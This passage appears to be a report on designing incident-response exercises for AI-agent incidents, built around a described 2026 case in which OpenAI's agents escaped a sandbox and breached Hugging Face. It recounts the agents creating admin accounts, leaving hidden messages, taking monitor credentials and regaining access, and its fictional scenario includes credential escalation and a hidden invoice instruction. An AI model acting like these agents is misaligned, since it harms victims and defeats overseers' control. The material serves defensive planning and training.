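According to Noqta, Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own hardware. A tabletop discussion would probably have missed this problem, because asking a model to go through the logs would have sounded sensible. In a functional exercise with realistic attack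 data, someone would have tried it and seen the refusal.

Otherwise, AI tools seem to have served Hugging Face well. SecurityBrief UK reports that language models sorted through its security data and helped to flag the intrusion, and that AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct it. Responders should therefore practise with the tools they will actually use, although this incident doesn't show how well the staff would have managed without AI.

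### How good the record is

OpenAI wrote most of the record of its own response and had an interest in how that response looked. Its account of the 27 June decision is still fairly credible, because the company gains nothing by admitting that its staff saw the warning and let the run continue. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, was less informative. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. The statement didn't mention the alert of 27 June, and neither did the updates of 28 and 29 July. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary, and companies often know little in the first days, but anyone studying an incident should still wait for the later account.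 Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI was under significant pressure from security researchers and others to publish more.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the models had done between 26 June and 13 July. Two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in all at OpenAI for the investigation. It did not cover how people responded to the agents, and the period it examined ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. A public inquiry like the one in Manchester would have questioned the staff who were on call and asked about their training.

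None of these accounts links an earlier exercise to a better or worse response. OpenAI told Axios in October that it holds exercises, but did not say when they began or whether anyone on call that summer had taken part. We therefore can't tell from the incident whether exercises work, though we can see which decisions mattered. OpenAI could help by publishing what its staff had rehearsed before June, even if they had rehearsed nothing.

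### What OpenAI changed

Within days, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, took the internal service that the agents had abused out of its research environment, and stopped all training and use of the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, covers further work to secure its research environments and monitor its models' written reasoning. These measures could reduce the number of incidents regardless of how well people respond to them.

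The changes to the response itself are closer to what an after-action report from an exercise would recommend. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is adding a protocol that will:

- set out which behaviour by a model requires escalation, according to its severity;
- make sure that warnings from monitoring systems or employees reach the right people;
- name the teams that must take part in a response;
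- clarify who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

These match the failures of June and July well. But in its description, OpenAI doesn't name an owner or deadline for any of them, or mention drills to test whether staff can follow the new protocol. The list therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's intended fixes work.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI goes further, arguing that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error). OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks. If a company claims in its safety case that it can stop its agents, including the results of unannounced drills would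 make its argument much stronger.

### What the 35 seconds measure

The most specific change is a central system for stopping AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks research jobs across the company and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest description of Control Room. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them on each request. OpenAI is working to make it immediate.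 If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it until service returns.

This is an improvement. Refusing requests by default means that agents can't keep running by disabling Control Room. A central list of jobs should also help responders find the right one to stop, and automatic pauses could remove the wait for a person in the clearest cases.

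But the 35-second count starts only at the order to stop, which came after the first warning. The table shows how much the measured time depends on the choice of start and finish.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room receives the order to stop | The job can no longer run | Up to 35 seconds |
| Alert of 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert of 19 July | OpenAI shuts down the last copy it found of the same family of models | 10 days |
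| Alert of 27 June | Responders begin stopping runs | 22 days |

The ten-day figure overstates the danger, because the last copy had little traffic and OpenAI doesn't say that this copy had done anything wrong. The 22-day figure is also debatable, because OpenAI ran many separate tests during that period. Even so, Control Room would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody gave it an order to carry out. On 19 July, it could have shortened only whatever part of the five and a half hours staff spent finding and stopping the runs.

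Stopping a model's output also leaves in place whatever its agents have already set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, shut down six of their programs and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The agents had also stored files and credentials on other companies' services. A drill that ends when the output stops would leave out this cleanup.

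It is unclear whether anyone has timed Control Room in a drill. 凤凰网 reports 35 seconds as the current maximum for a halt and gives a technical reason for it, but mentions no test. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, calls it a goal. These accounts can't both be quite right, and timing a few dozen halts of harmless jobs would settle whether 35 seconds is already the maximum. Olivier also cites an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures, so OpenAI should time the whole sequence from the alert onwards.

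OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes these measures as part of a broader approach. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after release. It has good reason to put prevention first, since keeping an agent contained is better than stopping it quickly after it gets out. But in July, agents got past several protections that OpenAI had thought sufficient, so the company also needs to know how well its staff respond when prevention fails.

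### What the US agencies ask for

NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance in October 2026, after that summer's escapes. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists its ten practices by stage ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The table compares them with what happened at OpenAI.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | At OpenAI in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and an organisation and staff ready to respond | Agents used an internal service as a message board from May |
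| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and checks that the monitors work and are secure | Agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool |
| Respond | Collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity | Staff let a run continue on 27 June |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents run again | Agents reached the internet the day after tests resumed |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly | Hugging Face learned the source a week after cutting off the agents |

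NIST, NSA and CISA devote one sentence to drills, advising companies to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Including detection and recovery is wise, because OpenAI's most damaging mistakes came at the beginning of the incident and at the restart. But the agencies don't specify a frequency, time limit or pass mark, so a company could follow their advice by running one tabletop exercise a year. An American nuclear plant, by contrast, has 15 minutes to classify an emergency and must report how often its staff succeed.

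The agencies also want companies to establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, each company has to invent its own scale. This can help an engineer decide whether to wake an executive, if the scale exists before the alert. But nobody can use these scales to compare companies, and companies have a reason to grade their own incidents leniently.

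The agencies' technical recommendation that companies write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, and build systems that enforce it automatically, could matter more than the drills. A rule that automatically paused any run whose agents used an unapproved channel might have stopped the 27 June run without relying on anyone's judgement on a Saturday. Such a rule would also cause false alarms, especially in hacking tests. If it halts harmless runs every day, researchers will push to loosen it, so a company should test it on past runs first.

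According to Johnson, the agencies also recommend policies that determine when to take a model or test offline, and warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because their tests produce more data than people can read. Exercises could test whether the people in charge still understand the monitors' output. Organisers could, for example, have a monitor falsely report no problems and see whether anyone notices other signs of trouble.

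The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. METR's researchers are well placed to explain why agents behaved as they did, while a firm that handles break-ins every week would know whether five and a half hours is a slow response. An exercise could use both, with researchers like METR's designing how the agents behave and an incident response firm judging how people respond.

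### What about the victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, an objection directly relevant to exercises.

The agencies advise AI companies to coordinate with affected parties and to create channels through which outsiders can report incidents. Such a channel might have helped in July, when Hugging Face had evidence about the agents' origin that OpenAI needed. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, so a hospital or a small software company will find little in it about what to do if someone else's agents break in.

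One could reply that victims already have plenty of advice, because an attack by an AI agent looks much like any other cyberattack to its target. Hugging Face treated the breach of its systems like any other cyberattack. It shut out the intruder and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Any company with a good plan for cyberattacks could do the same.

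Ordinary plans do leave gaps, though. A victim could ask an AI company to stop its agents, which usually isn't possible with a criminal, but it may not know whose agents they are or whom to call. The AI companies could agree on a shared contact point that sends a description of the attack to all of them and asks each to check its own runs. They could test it cheaply by sending an unannounced report from a pretend victim and timing the answers, as RAND did with health departments.

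Victims may also need AI tools that will help them during an attack. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for cybersecurity work, and encouraged others to apply. It is worth applying before an attack, because a company has little time to do so during one.

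## How to design an exercise for AI-agent incidents

Nobody appears to have tested which of two designs for an AI-agent exercise leads to a better response, so organisers must borrow rules from public health and cybersecurity. Even in those fields, most of the advice comes from people who have run many exercises and noticed what went wrong. Dausey and colleagues, who tried different designs in their 31 tabletops, wrote that they were not proposing their recommendations as proven best practices. Some of the rules also fit what happened in real emergencies, and these deserve more trust than those based on judgement alone.

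### Start from one decision

Dausey and colleagues advise beginning with the problems an exercise should address. For their flu exercises, they agreed with local officials on a few issues, such as hospital capacity and the use of antiviral drugs, before writing the scenario. A company that runs AI agents could start from a question such as "Can the on-call engineer stop a group of agents at night without a manager's permission?" and leave out anything that doesn't help to answer it.

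Training people, introducing them to each other and assessing them are conflicting aims, although the RAND researchers originally assumed that one exercise could do all three. If players choose a bad response, a facilitator who is training them should pause and help them rethink. In an assessment, the same help would spoil the result, and in an exercise meant to build relationships, it might embarrass someone in front of new colleagues. The review by Chambers and colleagues also recommends one main aim, although most of the exercises it covers had several. This recommendation is based on experience, and none of this shows that exercises with one aim lead to better responses.

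Each discussion should have a time limit and end in a decision. One of RAND's examples was "Should schools be closed at this point?" Similarly, "Do you stop these twelve agents now?" is better than "How would you respond?", because a group can answer the second question with a list of sensible actions that nobody has agreed to take.

### Choose the format to fit the question

*The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends discussion exercises for questions of strategy, policy and procedure, and operational exercises for testing systems and performance under stress. RAND's test calls to health departments, some of which went unanswered, support this division. The table applies it to AI agents.

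| Question | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Who may order a halt, and who decides if that person is asleep? | Tabletop |
| Whom must the company tell, and in what order? | Tabletop |
| Which work may stop, and for how long? | Tabletop |
| Does an alert at three in the morning wake anyone? | Unannounced drill |
| Does the halt stop every agent and everything the agents have scheduled? | Drill with harmless agents |
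| Do the logs survive the halt? | The same drill |
| How long does it take to replace every password and key? | Drill |
| Can the team combine clues that reach different people? | Functional exercise |
| Will the analysis tools accept real attack data? | Functional exercise |

The tabletop should usually come first, so that the drills have an agreed procedure to test.

Zacharis and colleagues estimate that a tabletop takes four to eight weeks to plan and a drill 16 to 32 weeks, though elsewhere they give a minimum of six months for discussion-based exercises. They wrote mainly for organisers of national or industry-wide exercises, where a drill may involve many organisations. A company that only wants to test whether its engineer answers a page can do so within a week.

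### Use the real plan and the real phone numbers

The best evidence for this rule comes from Manchester, where hospitals rehearsed the draft plan they used eight weeks later. RAND's tabletops add a reason to check contact details. Many health departments couldn't quickly warn doctors outside hospitals because they had no reliable way to reach them. An exercise with an invented contact list would hide that gap. Dausey and colleagues also found that small errors, such as an outdated hospital name, could distract players enough to take them out of their roles.

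Ready-made scenarios are cheaper and reach more organisations. Chambers and colleagues note that using them may reduce realism, particularly if the aim is to assess performance. A company can keep the plot but replace the staff, systems and suppliers with its own.

The company also needs an accurate list of what each AI agent can access. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests picking an automated account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can access. One person can do this without a scenario. SANS sells courses in these skills, but the test doesn't require one.

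### Keep it small, and repeat it

A small exercise makes it easier for people to speak openly. Dausey and colleagues warn that players may be less willing to take risks or make mistakes depending on who else is in the room. After running 25 exercises with 743 trainees, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues settled on teams of three (*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, 2026). Pairs sometimes had too narrow a range of views, and some members of larger teams took little part. But most of the trainees were students, and the organisers chose three from experience rather than by experiment.

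Organisers can take this rule too far by leaving out someone who would make the decision in a real incident. RAND tried bringing some participants, notably the police, into the scenario only at later stages, and the feedback was generally critical. Cutting issues is safer than cutting people who would have to deal with them. A larger group can split up for the discussion and compare decisions at the end.

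The evidence on how often to repeat an exercise is mixed, although the usual advice is to hold one every year. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skills in managing emergency airways and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' practical scores fell from 16.3 to 14.8 in the two months between refresher courses, although their knowledge scores rose. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* concludes that there is no consensus, because skills had declined at six months in some studies but lasted for 14 months in others.

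More practice doesn't always help people remember facts, either. *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention* compared new nurses who practised resuscitation repeatedly with nurses who had a single session, and found no significant difference in what they knew six months later. This is another reason to give engineers a checklist and spend practice time on tasks.

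A short drill every three months and a tabletop at least once a year would be a reasonable start, but these intervals are a judgement. A company can improve on them by timing how long it takes to halt its agents and practising more often if the times get worse. It should also repeat the exercise whenever it gives its agents new permissions or changes the model they run on, because the old answers may then be wrong.

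### What AI agents add

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that ordinary response plans assume predictable behaviour, faults that engineers can patch, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs. But an AI agent might do something different the next time it gets the same task, and responders may not know whether it malfunctioned, obeyed an attacker or followed a badly worded instruction from its own company.

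People tend to choose a response that fits their theory of the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario in which players advised the US president on how to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. They wanted faster ways to identify the attacker. Those would help, but a company also needs a response that makes sense before it knows who or what is behind the attack.

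In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) argues that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone starts using it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. In a 2021 analysis that Brennen cites, 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents did not involve an attacker. This is a good reason to include malfunctions in exercises. However, the figure is a poor estimate of the chance that any one incident involves an attacker, because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies gave agents wide access to their systems, and attacks may be less likely than malfunctions to become public.

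*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026) shows how a tabletop can keep the cause of an incident uncertain. In the exercise, a support agent at a small software company changes hotel bookings for 19 customers. The players first find evidence that a customer's message confused the agent, then that a model update changed its behaviour, and finally that someone else has been using its credential. Before they learn any of this, they have to decide whether to stop the agent. Synergetic Solutions, a consultancy that offers to run tabletops, hasn't published results from the exercise, so it is useful as a design example but not as evidence that tabletops improve incident response.

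Speed matters more with agents because they keep acting while people discuss what to do. If 12 agents each change three records a minute, every ten minutes of debate adds 360 records for somebody to check. The facilitator can display a running total on the wall, which shows players the effect of waiting without telling them what to do. This suggestion is based only on judgement.

Responders may also depend on the technology that has failed. If the company's analysis assistant runs on the same model as the agents, it could share their errors, and stopping the model would also stop the assistant. Models can also refuse to help, as Hugging Face found in July. It advises other companies to vet, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves. SANS adds that the victim of the July attack had not yet evaluated its own fallback model for hidden behaviour.

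In every AI-agent exercise, the agents should also affect someone outside the company who has information the responders need, and they should be doing some useful work that people will miss. Without these two features, stopping the agents is too easy.

### A payments company with 400 agents

In an invented scenario, a payments company runs 400 AI agents that match transactions, answer customers' queries and prepare payroll for other businesses. One morning, 12 of them start changing records outside their assigned tasks. The exercise mainly tests whether staff will contain the agents before knowing the cause.

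Only the organisers know what happened. The previous evening, a manager told a group of agents to clear all mismatched records by noon. One agent couldn't resolve its mismatches, so it found a credential with wider access and changed customers' records until the figures agreed. It left notes for other agents in a shared folder, and 11 of them did the same. Nobody told the agents to alter those records, so this is a control incident. That morning, the agents also read an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. They ignored it, but the players can't know that at first.

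| Time | What the players learn | Decision tested | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A monitor reports that 12 agents are changing records outside their tasks | Who may stop them, and must that person know the cause first? | The changes began at 07:50, and 40 agents can use the same credential |
| 09:20 | A haulage firm reports that its customers' refunds have gone to the wrong accounts | Does anyone connect this with the alert and hold further payments? | The firm's records are missing from the monitor's list |
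| 09:45 | The response assistant, which has called the changes routine corrections, proves to use the same model as the agents | How far can staff rely on it? | It summarised the agents' own descriptions and never checked the database |
| 10:15 | Three more agents join in, but a full halt would stop payroll for 30,000 people, due at the bank by noon | Who may order a full halt, and what may keep running? | The eight payroll agents use a separate credential, and their records are intact |
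| 11:00 | The agents' log shows that the 12 have stopped, but the database log shows a change at 10:40 under their credential | Has the halt worked? | One agent scheduled a program that is still running |
| 13:00 | A regulator asks when the incident began, whom it affected and whether it was an attack | Who answers, and what can they honestly say? | The haulage firm has already told the regulator about a change at 07:50 |
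| Next day | Managers want the agents back because 6,000 customers are waiting for replies | What must be true before a restart, and who approves it? | The agents' notes are still in the shared folder, with a second working credential |

**At 09:00**, an acceptable answer is to pause the 12 agents and keep their memory and logs for the investigation. Removing every agent's power to change customer records is also acceptable if the company can do it quickly. Waiting for an explanation is not, because pausing is right whether the agents are broken, hijacked or following a bad instruction. At three changes a minute each, the 12 agents could already have made 2,520 changes by the time of the alert (12 × 3 × 70 minutes).

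**At 09:20**, a player should treat the haulage firm's complaint as possibly part of the same incident, give the firm a named contact and ask which records are wrong. The company should also hold payments to any account whose details changed that morning. The players don't have to accept blame yet, but if they send the firm to the ordinary complaints queue, they will overlook evidence that the monitor missed some of the changes.

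**At 09:45**, the players could keep using the assistant to search logs while people check its findings against the database, or switch to another model the company has already tested. They could also work without AI if they can show that they have enough people. They shouldn't accept the assistant's reassuring summary, because it relied on the wrong record, but this is an ordinary mistake and they needn't assume that the assistant is colluding with the agents.

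**At 10:15**, the team has several defensible options. It could stop every agent except the eight that run payroll, once it has confirmed that those eight use a different credential and a person has compared their payment totals with last month's. It could stop all 400 agents and prepare payroll by hand, if it has done this before and can finish by noon. It could also accept late wages if it can't confirm that the payroll records are sound. It would not be acceptable to keep all 400 agents running to protect payroll, or to stop them all without explaining the halt to the employers.

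The company should agree beforehand how much harm would justify delaying wages, so that an engineer doesn't have to work that out alone. If the players can't name the person who is allowed to decide, the exercise has already exposed a problem worth fixing.

**At 11:00**, the team should treat the halt as unconfirmed and trust the record that the agents can't edit. It should copy the evidence, then block the credential and look for anything still using it. If copying would take long, the team should block the credential first. Synergetic Solutions includes a similar dilemma, in which revoking a credential stops the damage but destroys a lead. Here the program is still changing records, so the players can't wait for a complete investigation.

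**At 13:00**, one named person should give the regulator the confirmed facts, explain that the cause is still unknown and promise an update at a definite time. Blaming a software fault would be a guess, and so would ruling out an attack, since the team may by now have found the invoice. Saying the incident began at 09:00 would also be wrong, and the regulator already has evidence that it didn't. The organisers should replace the imaginary regulator's deadlines with those that apply to the company.

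**The next day**, the managers could restart the agents in stages, beginning with those that can only read records. Before that, staff should restore the altered records, remove the notes and the scheduled program, and replace both credentials, not just the one they know about. OpenAI found that, in its July incident, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using key material left behind by earlier agents. Staff should also agree on what would trigger another halt and have someone try to get around the repairs.

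### Running the scenario

The facilitator should reveal a hidden fact when a player asks a question or orders a check that would uncover it. This rewards investigation without requiring players to guess what the organisers are thinking. Synergetic Solutions has a sensible rule that reports in the story can be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players.

The script also has to work when participants make bad decisions. Vykopal and colleagues found that exercises could stall when trainees missed an action that the designer considered obvious. If nobody has paused the 12 agents by 10:15, a fictional executive can order the pause so that the conflicting logs at 11:00 still make sense. The observers should record that the order came from the script.

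The exercise would take three hours and 20 minutes, with 20 minutes for each of the seven injects and an hour for the debrief. Vykopal's trainees consistently wanted more time to discuss their decisions afterwards, so it would be better to drop an inject than to shorten the debrief. A company holding its first exercise could use only the injects at 09:00, 10:15 and 11:00, which test who has authority, what the company will sacrifice and whether a halt counts as finished.

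Organisers can change the cause when they repeat the exercise. If the agents obey the hidden instruction in the invoice in the second run, the first hour should go much the same way, but the players will need to give the regulator a different explanation and set different conditions for restarting. This change tests whether players learned to handle uncertainty or only remembered that the invoice was harmless.

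### What changes for an AI developer

In an exercise for a company that develops AI models, the 400 agents could be taking a hacking test inside a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents were. The decision at 09:00 then depends on whether the company has written down what the agents are allowed to attack.

The haulage firm becomes a company that the agents have broken into. The inject at 09:20 tests whether the developer checks its own runs when it hears of an unexplained attack elsewhere. At 09:45, the response assistant may also be the developer's own model, so the company needs a model from a different family or people who can read the evidence without a model's help.

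A halt at 10:15 might also mean losing a week of training or delaying a release, rather than interrupting payroll. No outsider is waiting for that work, so a full halt should be easier to justify. If staff still hesitate, the developer learns something about how they weigh research against safety.

If the same model is already in use outside the company, the developer may also have to warn customers or withdraw the model. The payments company can stop only its own agents and ask its supplier whether others have reported the same problem. At the restart, the developer must also decide whether the model needs more training or should never run again.

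An exercise could test OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A facilitator could give them evidence that stays ambiguous for half an hour and see whether they pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause even if everyone meets both targets. At their speed, the 12 payment agents would make another 2,160 changes in that hour.

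### Running a live drill safely

During a drill on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that Federal Communications Commission investigators had found that the recording that started the drill included the words "exercise exercise exercise", but also "this is not a drill". The employee who sent the alert wrote afterwards that he had believed the attack was real.

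Several safeguards were missing. The night supervisor told the day supervisor about the drill only minutes beforehand, without written notice, and each expected the other's shift to run it. One employee could send a live alert without a second person's approval. The agency also had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and took nearly 40 minutes to correct this one through the proper channels.

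In any unannounced drill, the person responding may think the emergency is real, so organisers should make sure that a player who believes the story can't do serious harm. They can do this by:

- giving the supervisors on every affected shift written notice, even if the players get none;
- using test agents that have no access to customers, money or outside networks;
- requiring a second person to approve any action that would reach the public or stop real work;
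- agreeing on a phrase that ends the drill at once, and preparing a correction in case a message gets out.

The first and third follow from the failures in Hawaii. McGinnis also recommended a closed test environment and clearer separation between live and test systems. The stop phrase is an ordinary precaution.

For a routine halt drill, organisers should use a simple program that changes dummy records at a steady rate, rather than ask a capable model to misbehave. The program will test the alert, the command and the logs, and it won't try to escape the test environment. It can't show whether the company could stop an agent that resists or hides copies of itself, so specialists should test that separately, with much stricter containment.

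The team also needs to test the real halt command rather than a mock-up. It can first use the command on a labelled group of harmless agents. Once that works reliably, it can schedule a full halt at a quiet time, with staff ready to restore service. Afterwards, someone should confirm that the real agents have restarted and that monitoring is on.

### What language models can write

Building a detailed cyber exercise by hand takes a lot of effort. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two paths of attack for a three-day exercise. Language models can reduce this effort, though they can also write exercises that look finished but don't work.

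In *ScenarioForge*, Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) asked models to design simulated networks for 50 exercises. When a leading model wrote the designs directly, the software could build at most 41 of them, even when the model had detailed guidance on structure and components. With ScenarioForge, which checks each design against a catalogue of existing components, both GPT-5.6 and the smaller Qwen3.8 succeeded in all 50 cases. The researchers were testing their own system, and for this comparison they checked only whether each network could be built, without running the exercise. Still, the smaller model's equal success suggests that organisers should set up such checks before paying for a better model.

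A person has to find the mistakes in a tabletop exercise, because no software checks it for errors when it is built. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two reviewers read 160 machine-written scenarios, and at least one reviewer noted a problem in 13 of them. The most common problems were unclear roles or tasks and incorrect risk labels. Those scenarios were for testing AI agents rather than people, so they give only a rough guide to how common mistakes might be in a tabletop. If individual injects had faults at the same rate, independently of each other, a set of seven would contain at least one fault about 45% of the time (1 − (147/160)^7).

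Vykopal and colleagues found AI assistants useful for small, well-defined jobs: rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variations on an inject and looking for gaps in the script. People still had to judge what the exercise should achieve, whether its logic worked and how hard it should be. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) divides the work similarly. A fixed model of the incident holds the timeline, tasks and assessment, and a language model writes only selected text, such as descriptions of alerts.

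For the payments company, a person should therefore decide the cause, the timeline, the hidden facts and the acceptable answers. A language model can then write the haulage firm's angry email, the response assistant's misleading summary and several hundred lines of plausible logs. Somebody must check that the logs match the story, because a change logged at 07:30 instead of 07:50 could lead the players to follow an unintended clue.

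### What language models can play

A language model could also play the haulage firm or the regulator, answering any question the players ask throughout the exercise. That would help a small company that can't spare five people for the back room. There is little evidence on how well this works, so the following advice is based on judgement.

When a model plays the characters in an exercise, the main danger is that it will make up a fact. If it plays a regulator and invents a deadline, the players may spend half an hour trying to meet it, and some may remember it as real. The model might also reveal the cause of the incident when a player asks a clever question, or play an angry customer who becomes cooperative too quickly. The organisers should give each character only the facts that the character would know, and have a person approve any reply that could change the course of the exercise.

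Organisers should keep the hidden facts away from the company's own AI tools. Otherwise the office assistant may reveal them to a player who asks about the incident. The scenario may also describe real weaknesses, such as a credential that 40 agents share, so the company shouldn't send it to an outside model without checking how the provider handles the data. For this reason, Vykopal and colleagues suggest smaller models that organisers can run locally.

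A human facilitator should still lead the debrief. Vykopal's team found that software could deliver the injects and record the players' actions, but a facilitator who relied only on the software might not know whether a quiet group was thinking or stuck. In the payments scenario, the engineer who said nothing at 09:00 may have known how to stop the agents but thought she wasn't allowed to.

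## How to score an exercise and make its lessons last

The payments company can score its tabletop by counting how many of the team's answers were acceptable. To measure how long a halt takes, it also needs a drill with harmless test agents. It should hold the drill in the same week as the tabletop and score the two together.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Timely and correct decisions | Decisions that were both on time and acceptable ÷ all decisions the scenario called for | Tabletop |
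| Time to halt | Time of confirmation that the agents have stopped − time of the first available warning | Drill |
| Agents confirmed stopped | Agents confirmed stopped by the deadline ÷ all agents that should have stopped | Drill |
| Unnecessary halts | Harmless alerts that led to a halt ÷ all harmless alerts | Drill |
| Time to notify | Time an affected party receives an accurate notice − time of the first available evidence that it was affected | Drill, with someone playing the affected party |

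The first measure works like the nuclear plants' score, so a correct decision that comes too late counts as a failure, and so does a decision nobody makes. The organisers should write down the decisions, acceptable answers and time limits before the exercise. Otherwise the evaluators may adjust the standard to suit what the team did.

To count the agents that should have stopped, evaluators need a list that the agents can't edit and that includes any programs they have scheduled.

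Organisers can count unnecessary halts only if they mix some harmless alerts into the drill. A company may decide to accept a few unnecessary halts for the sake of speed, but it should know how many occur.

As with the New York hospital drills, the record should also show how often the team never halted the agents or never notified the customer.

### Why one total is misleading

Two teams can each score 81%, by getting 13 of the scenario's 16 decisions right, when only one has the incident under control. That team forgets to give the haulage firm a named contact, to promise the regulator an update and to record who approved the restart. The other leaves the 12 agents running at 09:00, trusts the response assistant's summary at 09:45 and accepts the agents' own log at 11:00.

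Giving important decisions more points doesn't solve this. One of the student exercises that Švábenský and colleagues studied had five important tasks, worth two points each, and 12 secondary tasks, worth one each. The researchers kept the tasks separate in their analysis. If they had added up the points, a team that did every secondary task and only one important one would have scored 14 out of 22, while a team that did all five important tasks and nothing else would have scored 10.

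A total score also has to account for missing information. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a US government example of scoring a cyber incident's severity, combines several categories into one number. It counts blank categories as zero and warns that the score won't be accurate until the user has filled them all in. Early in an AI incident, when nobody knows the extent of the harm, a score like this would make the incident look mild.

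A company should report the five measures separately, name any failure on a critical decision, and write "not tested" where it has no result.

### Who should do the scoring

A team's manager is a poor choice of evaluator because she has a reason to score it generously and may be too used to its habits to question them. The practitioners on Savoia and colleagues' panel wanted enough trained evaluators from outside the organisation who could identify the root causes of failures. But an outsider may not understand the company's systems, so it makes sense to pair one with an engineer from another team.

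Outside evaluators should also see the scenario beforehand, in case the organisers have made it too easy. Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 managers in Iran's health system for *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*. The managers described, among other problems, a lack of reliable evaluation tools and leaders who treated drills as a performance.

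The company could develop its own evaluation form. There are few models to copy. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises*, which presents an Iranian form, reviewed 123 papers in full and found only ten that reported an evaluation of a health exercise. Savoia and colleagues' form combines a checklist of actions, a ten-point rating of how well people performed them and open questions about why something failed. For the payments company, the checklist might include whether anyone had paused the 12 agents by 09:20. If nobody had, the answer to an open question might show that the engineer was waiting for permission.

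Savoia and colleagues also point out that evaluators mostly observe individuals, while the aim is to assess the organisation. If an engineer halts the agents in four minutes because she helped to build the system, the result is weak evidence of what would happen on her colleague's shift. The company should repeat the drill with different people on call before it draws conclusions about its response.

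### Do the evaluators agree?

Two evaluators should score each decision separately before they discuss it. In a study by Švábenský and colleagues, two instructors who marked the student teams' emails differed on 10% of the scores, never by more than one step on a three-step scale. That is good agreement, but at the same rate evaluators would differ on one or two of 16 decisions, which matters if a team has improved by only four.

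The percentage on which evaluators agree can also be flattering. If two evaluators each passed 80% of decisions at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two evaluators actually agreed on 90% of decisions, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

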